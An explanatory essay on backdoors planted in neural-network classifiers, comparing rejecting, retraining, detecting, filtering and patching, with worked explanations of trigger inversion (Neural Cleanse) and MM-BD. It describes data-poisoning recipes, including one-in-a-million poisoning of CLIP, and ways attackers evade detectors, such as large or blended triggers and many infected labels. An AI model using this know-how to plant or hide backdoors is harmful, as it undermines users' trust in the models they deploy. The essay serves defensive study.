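# Patching a neural network that contains a backdoor, compared with rejecting, retraining and detecting

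## What is a backdoor, and what can a user do about one?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. Whoever planted the backdoor can use the trigger to force a chosen output. The network's operator usually doesn't know the backdoor exists. Research on backdoors dates from 2017, when several groups planted them in networks that recognise faces, handwritten digits and road signs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists later versions for speech, text and malware detection.

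Backdoors are possible because of the way people make and acquire neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives correct answers on a large set of examples. People don't write the weights as rules and can't easily read them as rules afterwards. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the standard attack, reports that training can take weeks of computation on many processors. It also describes how users commonly avoid this by paying a cloud service to train the network or by downloading a finished model and adapting it. Either way, users cannot check how the weights were produced.

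A user who suspects a backdoor can refuse the model, train a new one, test the model for infection, try to recover the trigger, block suspicious inputs, or patch the network so that the trigger stops working. These responses need different resources, and achieving one often does not achieve the others.

### A road-sign example

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues infected a classifier that sorts small photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. They picked one class at random as the target label, the output that the attacker wants. They then stamped a white square, 4 pixels by 4, into the bottom right corner of about one in ten training images and changed the labels of those images to the target label. Through ordinary training, the network learned to recognise road signs, but also to output the target label for any sign when the white square was in the corner.

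Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly, here 96.51%. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen label, here 97.40%. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write both as proportions. For a classifier $F$, ordinary test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, triggered test images $\tilde{x}_j$ and a target label $t$:

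$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{F(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{F(\tilde{x}_j) = t\}}{M}$$

$N$ is the number of ordinary images, and $M$ is the number of triggered images. The triggered images come only from classes other than the target, since a sign in the target class should get that label anyway.

Some backdoors are more complex. Gu and colleagues also built one that classifies each triggered handwritten digit as the next digit up (a 3 becomes a 4) and one that assigns a triggered road sign to a random wrong class. An attacker can restrict the trigger to inputs from certain classes. Wang and colleagues designed their defence around the simpler case, in which the trigger sends every input to a single label.

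### Why validation does not reveal a backdoor

A user can't detect a backdoor by running the model on a validation set, a collection of correctly labelled examples that the user has kept back. The set contains no images with the trigger, so nothing activates the backdoor during the test.

In the road-sign example, the backdoor has very little effect on ordinary performance. The infected network's accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a network that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on unaltered data. That gap comes to about 40 extra mistakes over the 12,630 test images. A user with 500 labelled images would expect one or two extra mistakes. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the infected networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the uninfected network's, and in some cases slightly below it.

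The user has no trusted, backdoor-free version of the network to compare with the one they received. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) makes this point by contrast with hardware security, where engineers may have a trusted "golden" chip to compare with a suspect one.

The attacker also aims for high validation accuracy. In the threat model of *BadNets*, the user accepts a model only if it reaches an agreed accuracy, so a competent attacker delivers one that does. The user can still reject a model that performs poorly, but a good score doesn't help them tell an honest supplier from a competent attacker.

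### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Wang and colleagues identify two differences. A backdoor's trigger works on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for. A backdoor also requires someone to tamper with the model, which an adversarial attack does not.

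The first of these distinctions doesn't always hold. NIST describes universal perturbations, single small changes that cause errors when added to most images, and researchers find them in networks that nobody has tampered with. The second distinction holds up better. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models, which seems right. An attacker who exploits such a bug is limited to the weaknesses the network already has, while one who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance and can pick something innocuous. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with an ordinary yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

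The leak matters for defence because anyone who looks for a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that redirects every input may also find such a pattern in a clean network.

### Who plants a backdoor

Attackers differ in how much of the training they control. A data-poisoning attacker can only add or alter training examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 and reached an ASR above 90%, without using any knowledge of the network or the other images. They also showed that the trigger can be a physical object, such as a pair of reading glasses. They wrote that one insider on the data-collection team could carry out the poisoning.

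A supply-chain attacker controls the training or the weights that the user receives, so they can poison as much data as they like, change the training settings, or set weights by hand. Adapting the model to a new task may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier for US road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

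When an attacker poisons the training data, whoever trained the model can search that data for suspicious examples, remove them and train again. Guo and colleagues therefore list defences that inspect the training set only for cases where the attacker does not run the training. But the user may not be the trainer. Someone who downloads a model from an honest company that unknowingly trained on poisoned images has only the finished weights, just like the victim of a supply-chain attacker. So the choice of response depends more on what the user has than on who the attacker was.

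The attacker's identity still matters in one respect, because a supply-chain attacker can shape the weights to withstand a defence they expect. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built such an attack in *Fine-Pruning* to test their own method.

Most research addresses the user who receives a finished model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training. They describe this as a worst case for the defender because the attack has already succeeded.

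It is unclear how often backdoor attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world and gives three documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. As NIST describes them, none involved a secret trigger. This is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because a successful one goes unnoticed.

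### What a user can do

The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* sorts defences by their goals and by the access and trust they require. The table below describes the six responses in similar terms.

| Response | Question it answers | What the user must hold | What comes out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the model | Can the user do without it? | Another supplier, or no need for the model | No exposure to this model | Whether it was infected; whether its replacement is clean |
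| Retrain from scratch | Can the user build their own? | Trustworthy training data, expertise, a large computing budget | A new model with none of the old weights | Whether the old model was infected; whether the data hide poison |
| Detect | Is the model infected, and which label is the target? | The model, some clean examples, computing power | A verdict and a suspected label | Often the exact trigger; the model itself is unchanged |
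| Identify | What pattern activates the backdoor? | As for detection, usually with access to the weights | A pattern that works like the trigger | Whether it matches the attacker's trigger; whether there are others |
| Filter inputs | Does this particular input carry a trigger? | Control over incoming data, clean examples, sometimes a recovered trigger | Blocked or altered inputs | Which triggered inputs get through; the backdoor is still there |
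| Patch | Can the user keep the model but disable the trigger? | Weights they can change, a validation set, sometimes a recovered trigger | An altered model with similar clean accuracy | Whether the attacker's trigger still works; whether there was ever a backdoor |

Terminology varies between papers. In the table, retraining means starting again with fresh weights, but *Neural Trojans* uses the word for continuing to train the suspect network on clean data, which is fine-tuning and therefore a kind of patch. In that paper's experiments on handwritten digits, fine-tuning cut the share of triggers that worked from over 99% to below 6%, while clean accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

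The same paper's best filter caught 99.8% of triggered inputs but also raised a false alarm on 12.2% of legitimate ones. That false alarm rate might be tolerable at a door with a guard beside it, but it would be hard to accept in a car that reads road signs.

Several rows can apply at once. For example, a user might detect an infection, then filter inputs for a week while patching the model. Other rows are unavailable to users who lack the resources they require. A user who has only the model and a validation set cannot retrain, and Wang and colleagues called mitigation "the only option" in that situation.

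### Patching without finding anything

Wang and colleagues had three goals: to decide whether a model is infected and which label is the target, to recover the trigger, and to make the backdoor ineffective. For the first two, they used trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a small input change that sends every input to one label. They contrasted this with *Fine-Pruning* and *Neural Trojans*, the only earlier defences they knew had been evaluated. They wrote that "neither offers detection or identification of backdoors" and that both assume a model already known to be infected.

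The first half of that description is mostly fair, though the filter in *Neural Trojans* does detect triggered inputs as they arrive. It doesn't determine whether the model itself has a backdoor. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then briefly trains the remaining network, doesn't determine this either, and it doesn't identify the trigger.

The defences in *Neural Trojans* and *Fine-Pruning* are more accurately called patch-only, because they run the same way whether or not the model is infected. The user in *Neural Trojans* does not know whether the vendor has hidden anything in the network. The user in *Fine-Pruning* has sent the training out to a party they do not trust, and does not need to confirm an infection before applying the defence. Guo and colleagues later allowed for this in their formal scheme, which defines detection as a function that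 takes a model and returns yes or no, and removal as a separate function that takes a model and returns a cleaned one. A defender may apply removal without detection, which they call pre-emptive.

A user can detect a backdoor correctly and still fail to remove it. Wang and colleagues tested Trojan Square, a model that recognises 2,622 faces and has a backdoor planted by another research group. Their detector correctly flagged the model and its target label, though it also wrongly flagged one other label. They recovered a pattern that set off the backdoor, then switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the pattern. Afterwards the recovered pattern worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues knew this because they had the original trigger. A user would have seen only the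 10.1% figure and would probably have thought the patch had worked. A different patch, which trained the network to give correct labels despite the recovered pattern, reduced the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

A patch can also remove a backdoor without the user being able to tell. Liu and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to a face-recognition network that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, so the patch removed the backdoor completely as far as the test could show. Clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%. A user without the sunglasses could have measured only clean accuracy, which gave no sign that there had been a backdoor. The reported results are all for infected networks, so they don't show what Fine-Pruning does to a clean one.

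## When is patching the only option?

Patching may be the only option when a user cannot replace an infected model. In a short passage called "Considering Viable Alternatives", Wang and colleagues accept that a user who detects a backdoor can reject the model and look for a different one, or pay a different service to train one. But such a service may be hard to find, because training takes resources and expertise, and the task may be so uncommon that no other supplier supports it. The user may also rely on transfer learning and depend on the owner of one teacher model, a large trained network that they adapt to their own task with far less data than they would need to start from nothing.

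They call patching "the only option" in another case, where the user has only the infected model and some validation data and so cannot retrain.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because this user can't build a replacement but may still be able to download one. The argument works only for a user who can neither train a new model nor find one. The number of such users depends on suppliers, data and prices.

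### Finding another model

The point about uncommon tasks is weaker than it used to be. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes classifiers for British wildlife photographed by automatic cameras, which is a fairly uncommon task. The project adapted DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model whose weights anyone can download. A training run on all the project's data took about 44 minutes on one graphics card and used 0.19 kWh of electricity. The run used so little memory that an ordinary consumer card would probably be enough, though the project didn't try one.

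A user who gives up a suspect wildlife classifier could replace it by the end of the day if they have labelled pictures to adapt another model. The wildlife project had plenty, including 5,410 image crops used only to check progress during training.

The price is low because DINOv2's developers had already paid for the expensive pretraining. The user now has to trust them instead of the previous supplier, because a backdoor can survive adaptation, as it did in Gu and colleagues' road-sign classifier. Rejecting a model makes most sense when the user has specific evidence against it, such as a positive result from a detector, and no such evidence against the replacement.

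Changing supplier may also achieve nothing if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned data. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which studies malware classifiers, warns that an attacker could slip poisoned samples into public malware collections. Two honest vendors who trained on such a collection could both sell a backdoored model.

### What retraining requires

Training a replacement requires the training data, which someone who downloaded a finished model never had. An organisation that once had the data may have lost access to it, and Nguyen and colleagues cite retention and privacy policies as common causes.

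Retraining also requires clean data. If the backdoor came from poisoned examples in the training set, a new network trained from scratch on the same data will learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's label, just as the old one did.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, in effect tested this. They poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, and trained two separate networks on the result. The trigger worked on 99.9% of test images in one network and 98% in the other. When they did the same with photographs of house numbers, the trigger worked more than 99.7% of the time in both networks. Other kinds of trigger give similar results. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, trained networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 data poisoned by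 ten different attacks, and the attack success rate averaged 98%.

If the attacker tampered only with the weights or the training procedure, the data are clean and retraining removes the backdoor. But a user who only suspects that a model has a backdoor usually doesn't know whether the attacker tampered with the data.

Cleaning the data is hard because the poison can be very sparse. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports that poisoning 400 of those pairs, or one in a million, is enough to plant a backdoor. The paper also found the existing remedies unconvincing, because stronger attacks had broken the methods for filtering training data, and researchers had tried the methods for training safely on poisoned data only on sets of fewer than 100,000 examples.

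A defender may also lack the computing power to retrain. Lukas and Kerschbaum say retraining even the smallest versions of CLIP takes "tens of hours on hundreds of GPUs", the processors that do most of this work. For their own CLIP experiments, they downloaded OpenAI's finished model and planted backdoors in it instead of training one from scratch.

The figures for newer models are larger. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes the successor to the model in the wildlife project, gives 61,440 GPU-hours for pre-training its main network. Someone who rented 256 of the same high-end chips would need ten days. The whole project used roughly 9 million GPU-hours, almost 150 times as much, but a user who follows the published recipe doesn't have to repeat the developers' experiments. The split is similar for language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such spending, estimated that only about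 a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. That is still around $500 million, and Epoch AI's 2026 figures put the growth in the cost of training the most advanced models at 3.5-fold each year.

Patching takes much less computation than retraining. Wang and colleagues report between a tenth and a hundredth as much for their patch, unlearning, which trains the network to give correct labels despite the recovered trigger. For most of their models, they made a single pass over a tenth of the training data, while ordinary training makes many passes over all of it. Ten full passes would process a hundred times as much data. The user also has to recover the trigger first, which takes additional computation.

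How much the saving matters depends on the size of the model. For DINOv3, a hundredfold saving reduces the cost from a research budget to a modest bill. A small classifier of road signs may already be cheap enough to train from scratch, in which case the user's obstacle is data rather than money.

The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* attributes 29–49% of the development cost of leading models to research staff. Developing small models also takes skill, as the next set of experiments shows.

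### Why the validation set is not enough

A user with a clean, labelled validation set could try to train a new model on it. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with fine-tuning the infected model, using between 50 and 2,500 clean images that the infected model had not trained on. The largest of these sets is 5% of the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and 500 images would be 1%.

| Clean images | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, infected model fine-tuned | House numbers, from scratch | House numbers, infected model fine-tuned |
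|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50% | 84% | 87% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 82% | 75% | 94% |
| 500 | 31% | 78% | 61% | 91% |
| 250 | 30% | 74% | 34% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | 46% | 12% | 76% |

The percentages are clean accuracy. Networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on the full, unpoisoned data reached 88% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on house numbers.

Training from scratch removed the backdoor, and the trigger worked at most 5% of the time in any of the new networks. But Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that resetting a model's weights also removes a backdoor, while making the model useless. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is right 31% of the time is close to useless too.

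The infected model does better because most of what it learned from tens of thousands of images, such as how to pick out edges, textures and shapes, is useful with or without the backdoor. Fifty images per class are too few to learn these features again. A network with a very large number of weights can fit such a small set closely and still do badly on new images.

In an experiment in *Trap and Replace*, clean accuracy was lower when the defenders retrained more layers from scratch. The network had 14 layers, and the clean set was 5% the size of the CIFAR-10 training data. Under one of the attacks, clean accuracy was about 84% when the defenders kept the early layers and retrained only the last three, and 75% when they retrained the last five.

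Zhao and colleagues' figures for training from scratch may be too pessimistic. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers often compare new methods with carelessly trained baselines. They trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the same number as in the table's third row, and tried 250 combinations of training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. The best combination reached 58% accuracy, compared with about 46% for typical default settings. Zhao and colleagues got 31% with a different network, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly explains some of it. A user without experience in tuning would probably get closer to the default figure.

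Even 58% is far below what the full data would give. The same is true on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, where Brigato and colleagues got 45% by training on 50 images per class, about 4% of the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum report 70% for a smaller network trained on all of the data.

Some tasks are easier. In the same benchmark, 500 satellite images were enough to train a model to classify ten types of land cover with 90% accuracy. A user who has a similar task and can accept that accuracy may be able to train a new model on the validation set and discard the old one. Whether the validation set is too small therefore needs to be checked for each task. The user should also hold some images back from training. Brigato and colleagues used about 40% of their small sets to choose the training settings, then measured the final accuracy on separate test images that a real user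 might not have.

### Four users

A user's options depend on what data and computing power they have. A company that collected its own images, sent them to a cloud service for training and now distrusts the service still has clean data. If it can also afford the computation, it should normally retrain, because a new model trained in-house contains nothing that the service put there, and no test of a patched model offers the same assurance. Patching could still be sensible if the model is very expensive to train, or as a stopgap while the new one trains. If the company has the data but not the computers, it has to find another service, and again faces the difficulty that Wang and colleagues started from.

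A user whose data are poisoned may still have the computing power to retrain. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe an honest provider in this position, who trains on images scraped from the web because a smaller, trusted collection would not give an accurate model. Ordinary retraining would restore the backdoor, but the provider can change the training method.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) gives a method for training a network on poisoned data. It relies on networks tending to learn poisoned examples more easily than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the method trains for 20 passes over the data, then sets aside as suspicious the 1% of examples that the network fits best. It trains for another 60 passes on all the data to raise clean accuracy, and uses the last 20 passes to make the network unlearn the examples it set aside.

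In *Trap and Replace*, the network must also reconstruct each input image during training. This pushes most of its layers to learn real visual features and leaves the backdoor mainly in the last few layers. The user then replaces those layers with new ones trained on a small clean dataset.

In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Trap and Replace*, this reduced the average ASR from 98% to under 5%, but clean accuracy also fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. Anti-Backdoor Learning left an average ASR of about 10% in the same tests, and on road signs one attack's trigger still worked every time. These comparisons come from the *Trap and Replace* paper, so they may somewhat favor its own method. Even so, this provider has several options to try before patching, and can still patch afterwards.

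A user who has only the finished model and a validation set can use neither method. *Trap and Replace* lists as a limitation that it cannot clean a model without the poisoned training set. Nguyen and colleagues give a realistic example of such a user, a security team that bought a malware classifier or took one from an open repository. When its analysts notice that the classifier has passed malware as safe, they can patch it by fine-tuning its weights on a small dataset, which is more practical than retraining in full. If no comparable classifier is available, Wang and colleagues' argument applies.

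Much of the evidence for patching comes from defenders who had better data than this team has. In the unlearning experiments, Wang and colleagues took their clean images from the original training data, and for one face-recognition model they used all of it. Abad and colleagues object to defences that assume access to training data, because people who download models rarely have any of it. They recommend that researchers instead use separate examples of the same kind, which are closer to what a validation set contains.

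A user with only query access can send inputs to a model on somebody else's server and read the outputs. They cannot see or change the weights, so they cannot patch the model. They can screen their inputs, check the outputs, ask the provider to fix the model, or stop using it.

### Does the user have to deploy the model?

Another premise of the argument is that the user will deploy the model. Wang and colleagues wrote that *mitigation* was the only option, by which they meant both patching the network and using a filter to block triggered inputs. The filter doesn't change the weights, so even their version of the argument gives the user an option besides patching. They proposed the filter partly to gain time while the user patches, and suggested that in some applications the system could give a suspicious input a safe default label instead of refusing it.

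The filter can miss triggered inputs. It compares the network's internal activity on each new input with the activity that the recovered trigger causes, so it depends on how well the trigger was recovered. When the filter was set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, it missed 28.5% of the triggered images for one of the face-recognition models, though it did far better on most of the others.

Lukas and Kerschbaum expect a user who detects a backdoor to have human evaluators check the model's outputs, looking harder at any with the suspected target label. This can take fairly little work. If a detector singles out one class of a 43-class road-sign model, and all the signs are equally common, a person needs to look at about one output in 43. Checking works well for sorting a backlog of photographs, but nobody has time to do it in a moving car.

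The user can also limit where inputs come from. If a model processes only an archive's own scans, an outside attacker has few chances to present the trigger. This doesn't help if the system uses a camera on a public street.

The user can also decide not to deploy the model. People tend to leave this option out because it seems like giving up on the problem, but often an older system or a person is already doing the job. Not deploying is most attractive where a triggered error would be most dangerous. These uses also seem to need patching most, because filters and human checks tend to be hardest to apply there. A car maker with an infected sign reader and no replacement could patch it and hope the patch works, or it could leave the driver to read the signs for another year, which would cost money and be less convenient.

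Patching is therefore the only option when the user has to run this particular model, can change its weights, and can neither control the inputs nor check the outputs well enough to be safe. Otherwise, other measures are alternatives to patching or can be used alongside it.

### Does research concentrate on the wrong stage?

Few users strictly need to patch, yet most defences are designed for models that have already been trained. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% act during it. Fewer than 5% act before training or combine stages, and under 1% cover the whole process. Abad and colleagues argue that this concentration neglects the stages at which a defence is more effective, and they recommend more work on preventing backdoors. Their own experiments give this argument some support, since the only defence that still worked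 well on ImageNet is applied before training.

Many people now start from a pre-trained model and cannot inspect its training data because they never received it, so defences that act before training are impractical for them. Others have data but rely on an online service to train or fine-tune a closed model, and must take the result as it is.

Both points seem right to me in substance, but they concern different people. A developer who cleans the training data protects everyone who later downloads the model, which is a good reason to put more research into cleaning. But this doesn't help a user whose supplier didn't clean the data or is the attacker. Abad and colleagues counted papers rather than users, so their figures can't show how research effort should be divided. The 60% also includes detectors and input filters, not just patching.

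## How can a user tell whether a model is infected?

The usual way to test a model for a backdoor is trigger inversion, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each label, the user works out the smallest change that would make the model give every image that label. In a clean network, making every road sign register as a speed limit sign should take a large change, because the change has to override whatever is on the sign. In an infected network, the attacker's white square covers only 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels and works on nearly every sign, so the smallest change that works for the target label should be about that size or smaller.

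### Searching for a small trigger

Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern, $\Delta$, gives a colour for every pixel. The mask, $m$, gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how much of the original image the pattern covers. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For an image $x$, the altered image is

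$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. An optimiser then adjusts the mask and the pattern, but not the network's weights, to make the following quantity as small as possible over the clean images:

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $f$ is the network and $y_t$ is the candidate label. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the candidate label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The second term is a weight $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask's values. The white square has an L1 norm of 16.

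Reducing one term tends to increase the other. Pasting a complete picture of a speed limit sign over every image would make the first term tiny and the second very large, and leaving the images unchanged would do the opposite. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the optimiser makes the mask as small as it can while the candidate trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

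Since the user doesn't know the target label, they have to run the search once for every label. The road-sign classifier needs 43 runs. For YouTube Face, a model that recognises 1,283 people, each run took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole test took 5.2 hours on one 2019-era graphics card. For the most complicated models, the test could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues also made the test faster. The search gets close to its answer in the first few steps, and the remaining steps refine it. They therefore stopped early, then finished the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 random labels for comparison. The test on YouTube Face then took 1.3 hours and still found the infected label.

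### Deciding which label stands out

The search returns a trigger for every label, even in a clean network, because a large enough change to an image can always make the network output a given label. No fixed size separates a backdoor from an ordinary weakness, since trigger sizes depend on the images and on how different the classes are. Wang and colleagues therefore compare trigger sizes across labels and look for one that is unusually small.

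Suppose a model has ten labels, and the search finds triggers with L1 norms of 60, 62, 65, 58, 70, 66, 61, 63, 68 and 12. The median is 62.5. The next step is to measure how far each size is from the median and take the median of those distances, which is 3.0. This is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of the last label is then

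$$\frac{|12 - 62.5|}{1.4826 \times 3.0} = \frac{50.5}{4.45} \approx 11.4$$

Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. The last label's index is far above 2. The label with a trigger of size 70 has an index of 1.7, and they wouldn't flag it even if its index were higher, because its trigger is larger than the median.

Medians are useful here because a single extreme value barely moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the last label would be only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because its own small size lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

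The test can also flag a clean model. If the last label had a size of 53 instead of 12, its index would be 2.1, and the user would get a warning even though its trigger is only slightly smaller than the next smallest. False alarms become more likely as the number of labels grows. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would have triggers small enough to be flagged. A clean model with ten labels would then have about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 labels would have more than an even chance.

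### The 2019 results

Wang and colleagues tested six infected models and their clean counterparts. All the infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The same gap appeared when they repeated the experiment with half of the test images instead of the training images. This is encouraging for a user who has only a validation set, although half of the road-sign test set is still more than 6,000 images.

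The test was less precise about which labels were infected. On the infected YouTube Face model, it found the target label but also flagged 23 uninfected ones. The bell curve would predict about 29, but the clean version of the same model had no label above the threshold, so real trigger sizes don't follow the curve closely. Wang and colleagues argued that the extra labels were not a problem in practice, because they were more vulnerable than the others and the user would benefit from knowing this.

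About a dozen models are too few to estimate how often the test is wrong. The clean models' scores show that a threshold of 2 worked here, but a false alarm rate of 10% or even 20% could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Backdoors that the outlier test misses

The test assumes that the trigger is small, that few labels are infected, and that the trigger works on images of every class. Wang and colleagues tried breaking each assumption.

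They enlarged the white square on the road signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Above 14 by 14, or about 19% of the image, the target label no longer stood out from the others. The limit depends on the task, and on YouTube Face they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. They noted that people can see large triggers more easily. But a trigger can also cover the whole image faintly, for example by blending in another picture or slightly warping the original, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists both among the triggers this test can miss.

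An attacker can also infect many labels, each with its own trigger. On the road signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. In an extreme version of the ten-label example, if five labels had triggers of size 12 and the others kept sizes from 61 to 70, the median would fall between the two groups, and each infected label would have an index of only 0.7. In the experiments, the search still found smaller triggers for infected labels than for uninfected ones, but comparing their sizes no longer singled them out, because each additional infected label makes the other infected ones stand out less.

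Some triggers work only on certain source classes. For instance, a trigger might make a model read stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. The ordinary search may miss such a trigger because it looks for a change that works on every class. Wang and colleagues suggested searching each pair of source and target labels separately, and this worked on a handwritten-digit model with one infected pair. But at 14.6 seconds a run, testing every pair of labels in YouTube Face would take about nine months on the same graphics card. They proposed a faster way of dividing up the search but left its evaluation to later work.

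A trigger meant for certain classes often affects other classes too, which helps the defender. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) call this collateral damage in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, and show that an attacker can reduce it by adding training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then learns when to ignore the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

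The same paper explains a more general weakness of tests that look for an outlier. A label's score depends partly on any trigger and partly on the ordinary features of its class. If a class is very distinctive, a small piece of its normal appearance may make the network choose it, so its label looks infected even in a clean model. In an infected model, a distinctive class can score as high as the real target and hide it. Weak backdoors can also go undetected for a similar reason.

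Yang and colleagues address this by penalising the search for using features that clean images of the class already have. This removes most of what the search could exploit for an uninfected label but leaves the trigger for the target label. The penalty can be added to existing detectors and needs a few clean images of each class. Yang and colleagues report that it makes several detectors more sensitive, including the 2019 method.

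### Detecting a backdoor without recovering the trigger

Trigger inversion requires guessing the trigger's form. The mask and pattern suit a patch stuck onto an image but describe a slight warp poorly. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the guess by looking at how confident the network can become.

A classifier scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. For each class, MM-BD starts from 30 images of random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the margin as large as possible. The resulting images need not look like anything, and the method uses no clean images. The target class of a backdoor tends to have an unusually large maximum margin because the same trigger appeared in many training images and the network learned to respond to it strongly.

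The paper illustrates this with a simple linear classifier, where each class has a weight vector $w$ and its score is $w \cdot x$. Suppose that the classifier gets every training image right by a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean image $x$ from source class $s$ and the same image with a trigger $v$, labelled as target class $t$, must then satisfy

$$(w_s - w_t) \cdot x \geq \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad (w_t - w_s) \cdot (x + v) \geq \tau$$

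Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_t - w_s) \cdot v \geq 2\tau$. The trigger must contribute at least twice the margin that an ordinary image needs, because it has to cancel the image's own evidence for class $s$ and then put class $t$ ahead by $\tau$. Real networks are not linear, so for them the claim depends on experiments.

MM-BD then checks whether the largest margin is too large to be chance. It fits a curve to the margins of the other classes and calculates

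$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $r_{\max}$ is the largest margin and $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the probability, according to the curve, that an uninfected class has a margin no larger than this. The exponent allows for the fact that a model with more classes has more chances to produce a large margin. The method flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared this with Neural Cleanse, the 2019 trigger-inversion method. Each row of the table covers 30 models and shows the percentage that each detector flagged. For infected models, a detection counted only if the detector also named the right target label.

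| Models | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch as trigger | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one altered pixel | 37% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, blended patch | 33% | 100% |
| Road signs, clean | 33% | 10% |
| Road signs, faint chessboard over the image | 90% | 73% |
| Road signs, one altered pixel | 67% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse did well on patch triggers, which it was designed for, but often flagged clean models. On a third dataset, TinyImageNet, it flagged 70% of them. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse, which had only ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the road signs. Some users have no more than that, but a user with a few thousand validation images might get better results. MM-BD was also faster, taking 37 seconds on a road-sign model, while Neural Cleanse took nearly seven minutes.

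A user who lowers the threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more infected models. Across all the CIFAR-10 models in the paper, the threshold of 0.05 caught 91.3% of infected models and flagged 11.3% of clean ones. In theory, it should have flagged only 5% of clean models, but the nine other classes give too few margins to fit the curve well. A threshold of 0.01 caught 85.3% of infected models and flagged 6.7% of clean ones, while 0.005 caught 82.3% and flagged no clean models.

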